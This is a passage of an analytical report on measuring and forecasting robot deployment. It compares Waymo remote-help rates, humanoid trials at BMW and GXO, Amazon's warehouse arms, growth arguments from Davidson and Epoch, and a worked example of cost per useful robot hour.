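| Average length of a ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles | +8% |
| Miles with a rider aboard | about 16.5 million | about 17.3 million | +5% |
| Remote-help stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0% |
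| Remote-help stops per 1,000 miles with a rider | about 8.4 | about 9.3 | about +11% |

Depending on the measure, Waymo's service grew by 18%, grew by 5% or shrank by 3%. Miles with a rider aboard come closest to measuring useful output. In the third quarter, 47.9% of all miles had no rider. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that they may have been poorly distributed after Waymo paused freeway driving earlier in the year.

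Remote-help rates can't be compared directly with take-over rates, because they count different kinds of intervention. Waymo's staff remotely helped its 2026 cars, which have nobody at the wheel, about once every 206 miles. Waymo reported one take-over per 11,000 miles for its 2019 test cars, which had a person at the wheel all day. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that the service had become more than fifty times worse.

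Time is the better unit, and the length of each stop would help a forecaster more than the number of stops. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, they drove for about 2.2 million hours in the quarter. At one minute a stop, 161,824 stops come to 2,700 hours, or 0.1% of driving time. At ten minutes a stop, the share would be 1.2%.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

The best-known humanoid trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where robots from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding station. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts on weekdays, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Assembly Magazine (2025) says two robots took part over 11 months.

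Those totals allow a rough estimate of useful hours. Each cycle loads three parts, so loading 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles. BMW's line required a cycle every 84 seconds, and at that pace 30,000 cycles take 700 hours. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, an average of one cycle every 150 seconds. That running time may include waiting for cars, early tests or hours when both robots were on, so the average doesn't prove the robots were slow. But a person keeping pace with the line would have done the job in 700 hours, about four months of full-time work.

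Figure defined three good measures for the trial: time per cycle (target 84 seconds), the share of cycles with all three parts placed correctly (target more than 99%), and the number of times a person had to pause or reset the robot (target zero per shift). It published these targets but not the robots' results, and it didn't say whether anyone steered the robots remotely. Figure did report that the forearm failed more often than any other part.

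Set-up took about four months, judging by Figure's timeline. Robots arrived at the plant within six months of the model's first start-up and were in full use on the line within ten. Those four months covered one task, which an ordinary industrial arm could also do with suitable fixtures.

Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at the plant, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* that BMW would continue with the newer Figure 03, using it to put parts in order for the line. This is encouraging, but it wouldn't count as a reorder under the definition above, because both the robot and the job are new.

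Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The commercial contract dated from June 2024, so the average was fewer than 300 totes per working day, which a person could move in an hour or two. The robots were doing paid work, which puts them ahead of most humanoids, but the total doesn't show how many robots were used or how often people helped them.

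Amazon has the most evidence of robots working at human speed. *Stow* (2025) reports that a robot arm put more than 500,000 items onto crowded fabric shelves in one large Amazon warehouse, packing about as fast and as tightly as people. Amazon also said that year that Vulcan, its robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three quarters of the types of item the company stores and would call a person for the rest. This describes a partly capable machine honestly, and managers can use the remaining quarter to work out how many people they still need. But the arm does one job at a fixed station, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a general-purpose robot would work.

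Most humanoids are further behind. The IFR says most uses are still specialised and often need teleoperation. It also blames high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry, which in this report's terms means that the cost per useful hour is too high.

### Signs that production is about to grow

Robot makers have to secure parts, factories and data before they can ship robots, so those purchases can give earlier warning than sales.

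Actuators, the units of motor and gears that move a joint, are probably the most informative part to track. FRIDAY, the humanoid that *HolidayFactory 1.0* uses in its simulations, has 75 joints including its fingers, while a typical industrial arm has six. This means 48,000 such humanoids would need as many joints as all 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025. Makers will probably ship more humanoids than that in 2026, but most are much simpler than FRIDAY and finger motors are tiny, so the real demand for actuators is lower. Still, a forecast of millions of dexterous humanoids implies a supply chain many times larger than the one that serves industrial robots. Outsiders can check for this growth in the orders that some listed precision-gear makers report.

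Announced factory capacity, such as Tesla's for Optimus, would be more useful alongside actual monthly output. Capacity can also change quickly once a machine is worth buying. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would mean doubling the fleet about every six months.

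Hours of robot training data are an even earlier sign, though more of capability than of scale. Ten thousand robots practising for 2,000 hours a year would record 20 million hours, 16,000 times as much as the BMW trial. But an hour on a new task in a new building is more useful for training than the thousandth hour on the same task in the same building, so a forecaster also needs the number of different tasks and sites. Companies hold this data but seldom say how varied it is.

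Prices are public for many robot models, but they are a weak signal for forecasting factory automation, because most of the cost is in integration and a cheap robot that needs constant help is still expensive to run.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Some economists and AI researchers think growth could become far faster than anything in the robot statistics. Without more people to run them, each extra machine adds less output than the last. They argue that this limit would disappear if machines could do the people's work too, because factories could produce their own workforce. The speed of growth would then depend mainly on how long a set of robots and factories takes to produce a copy of itself.

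Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages of automation in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. AI systems first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

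Humanoid shipments that double every year would grow much faster than the industrial robot stock, which takes about eight years to double at 9% growth. But they start from a small base. If makers ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments double every year, annual shipments will reach 1.7 million in 2031 and 55 million in 2036.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to this kind of argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They found most of the objections unlikely to be decisive and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. The objections they left most open include regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

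The bottleneck objection is the hardest to dismiss, because a robot factory needs copper, chips, bearings, electricity and buildings, and whichever is slowest to supply limits the pace.

Steps that still need people also limit growth. If robots do nine tenths of the work of making robots, human labour can support at most ten times as much output, and growth then stops unless robots can do the remaining tenth.

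The rollout of driverless cars is a practical objection to the fast view. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, according to IIHS, and six years later it had about 4,000 cars. Permits, maps, depots and the cost of each car all slowed its growth. Defenders of the fast view can reply that people still built those cars and ran the company, so the case doesn't test what happens when machines do both. That is fair, but it means their argument applies only once robots can do nearly all physical work, and the deployments above are far from that.

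Robots can speed up their own production only if each one saves more labour over its life than people spend making, installing and maintaining it. Forecasters can test this condition with the useful-hour formula.

### Counting units or counting work

Suppose three companies each sell one kind of robot. The figures below are invented but consistent with the evidence above. The humanoid works at about a third of human speed, and the arm's cost assumes a $65,000 robot in a $195,000 system that lasts twelve years.

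| | Humanoid | Warehouse carrier | Welding arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in a year | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Share put to paid work | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Hours each works per year | 1,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Relative speed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Human help per robot hour | 0.15 hours | 0.02 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Useful hours per working robot | 180 | 1,920 | 7,250 |
| Useful hours, all robots | 270,000 | 5.2 million | 7.25 million |
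| Yearly cost per robot | $28,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost per useful hour | $156 | $4 | $3 |

The humanoid ranks first by units sold and the welding arm last, but the order reverses when they are ranked by hours of human work replaced. The 1,000 arms replace 27 times as many hours as the 5,000 humanoids. The largest single cause is the difference between relative speed and help, which is 0.15 for the humanoid and 1.45 for the arm.

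A lower price would not make the humanoid competitive with a human worker. Its yearly cost assumes $40,000 for the robot and $20,000 for installation, spread over three years, plus $8,000 for upkeep. Halving the robot's price would cut the cost per useful hour only to about $119, still four times what a worker on $30 an hour costs.

Better software would have a much larger effect. If the humanoid's relative speed rose to 0.8 and the help it needs fell to three minutes an hour, each working robot would provide 900 useful hours a year at about $31 per useful hour. If it could also run for 4,000 hours a year at the same yearly cost, it would provide 3,000 useful hours at about $9 each. With all 5,000 robots in paid work, the total would be 15 million useful hours, more than the carriers and the arms combined, while the sales count would still be 5,000.
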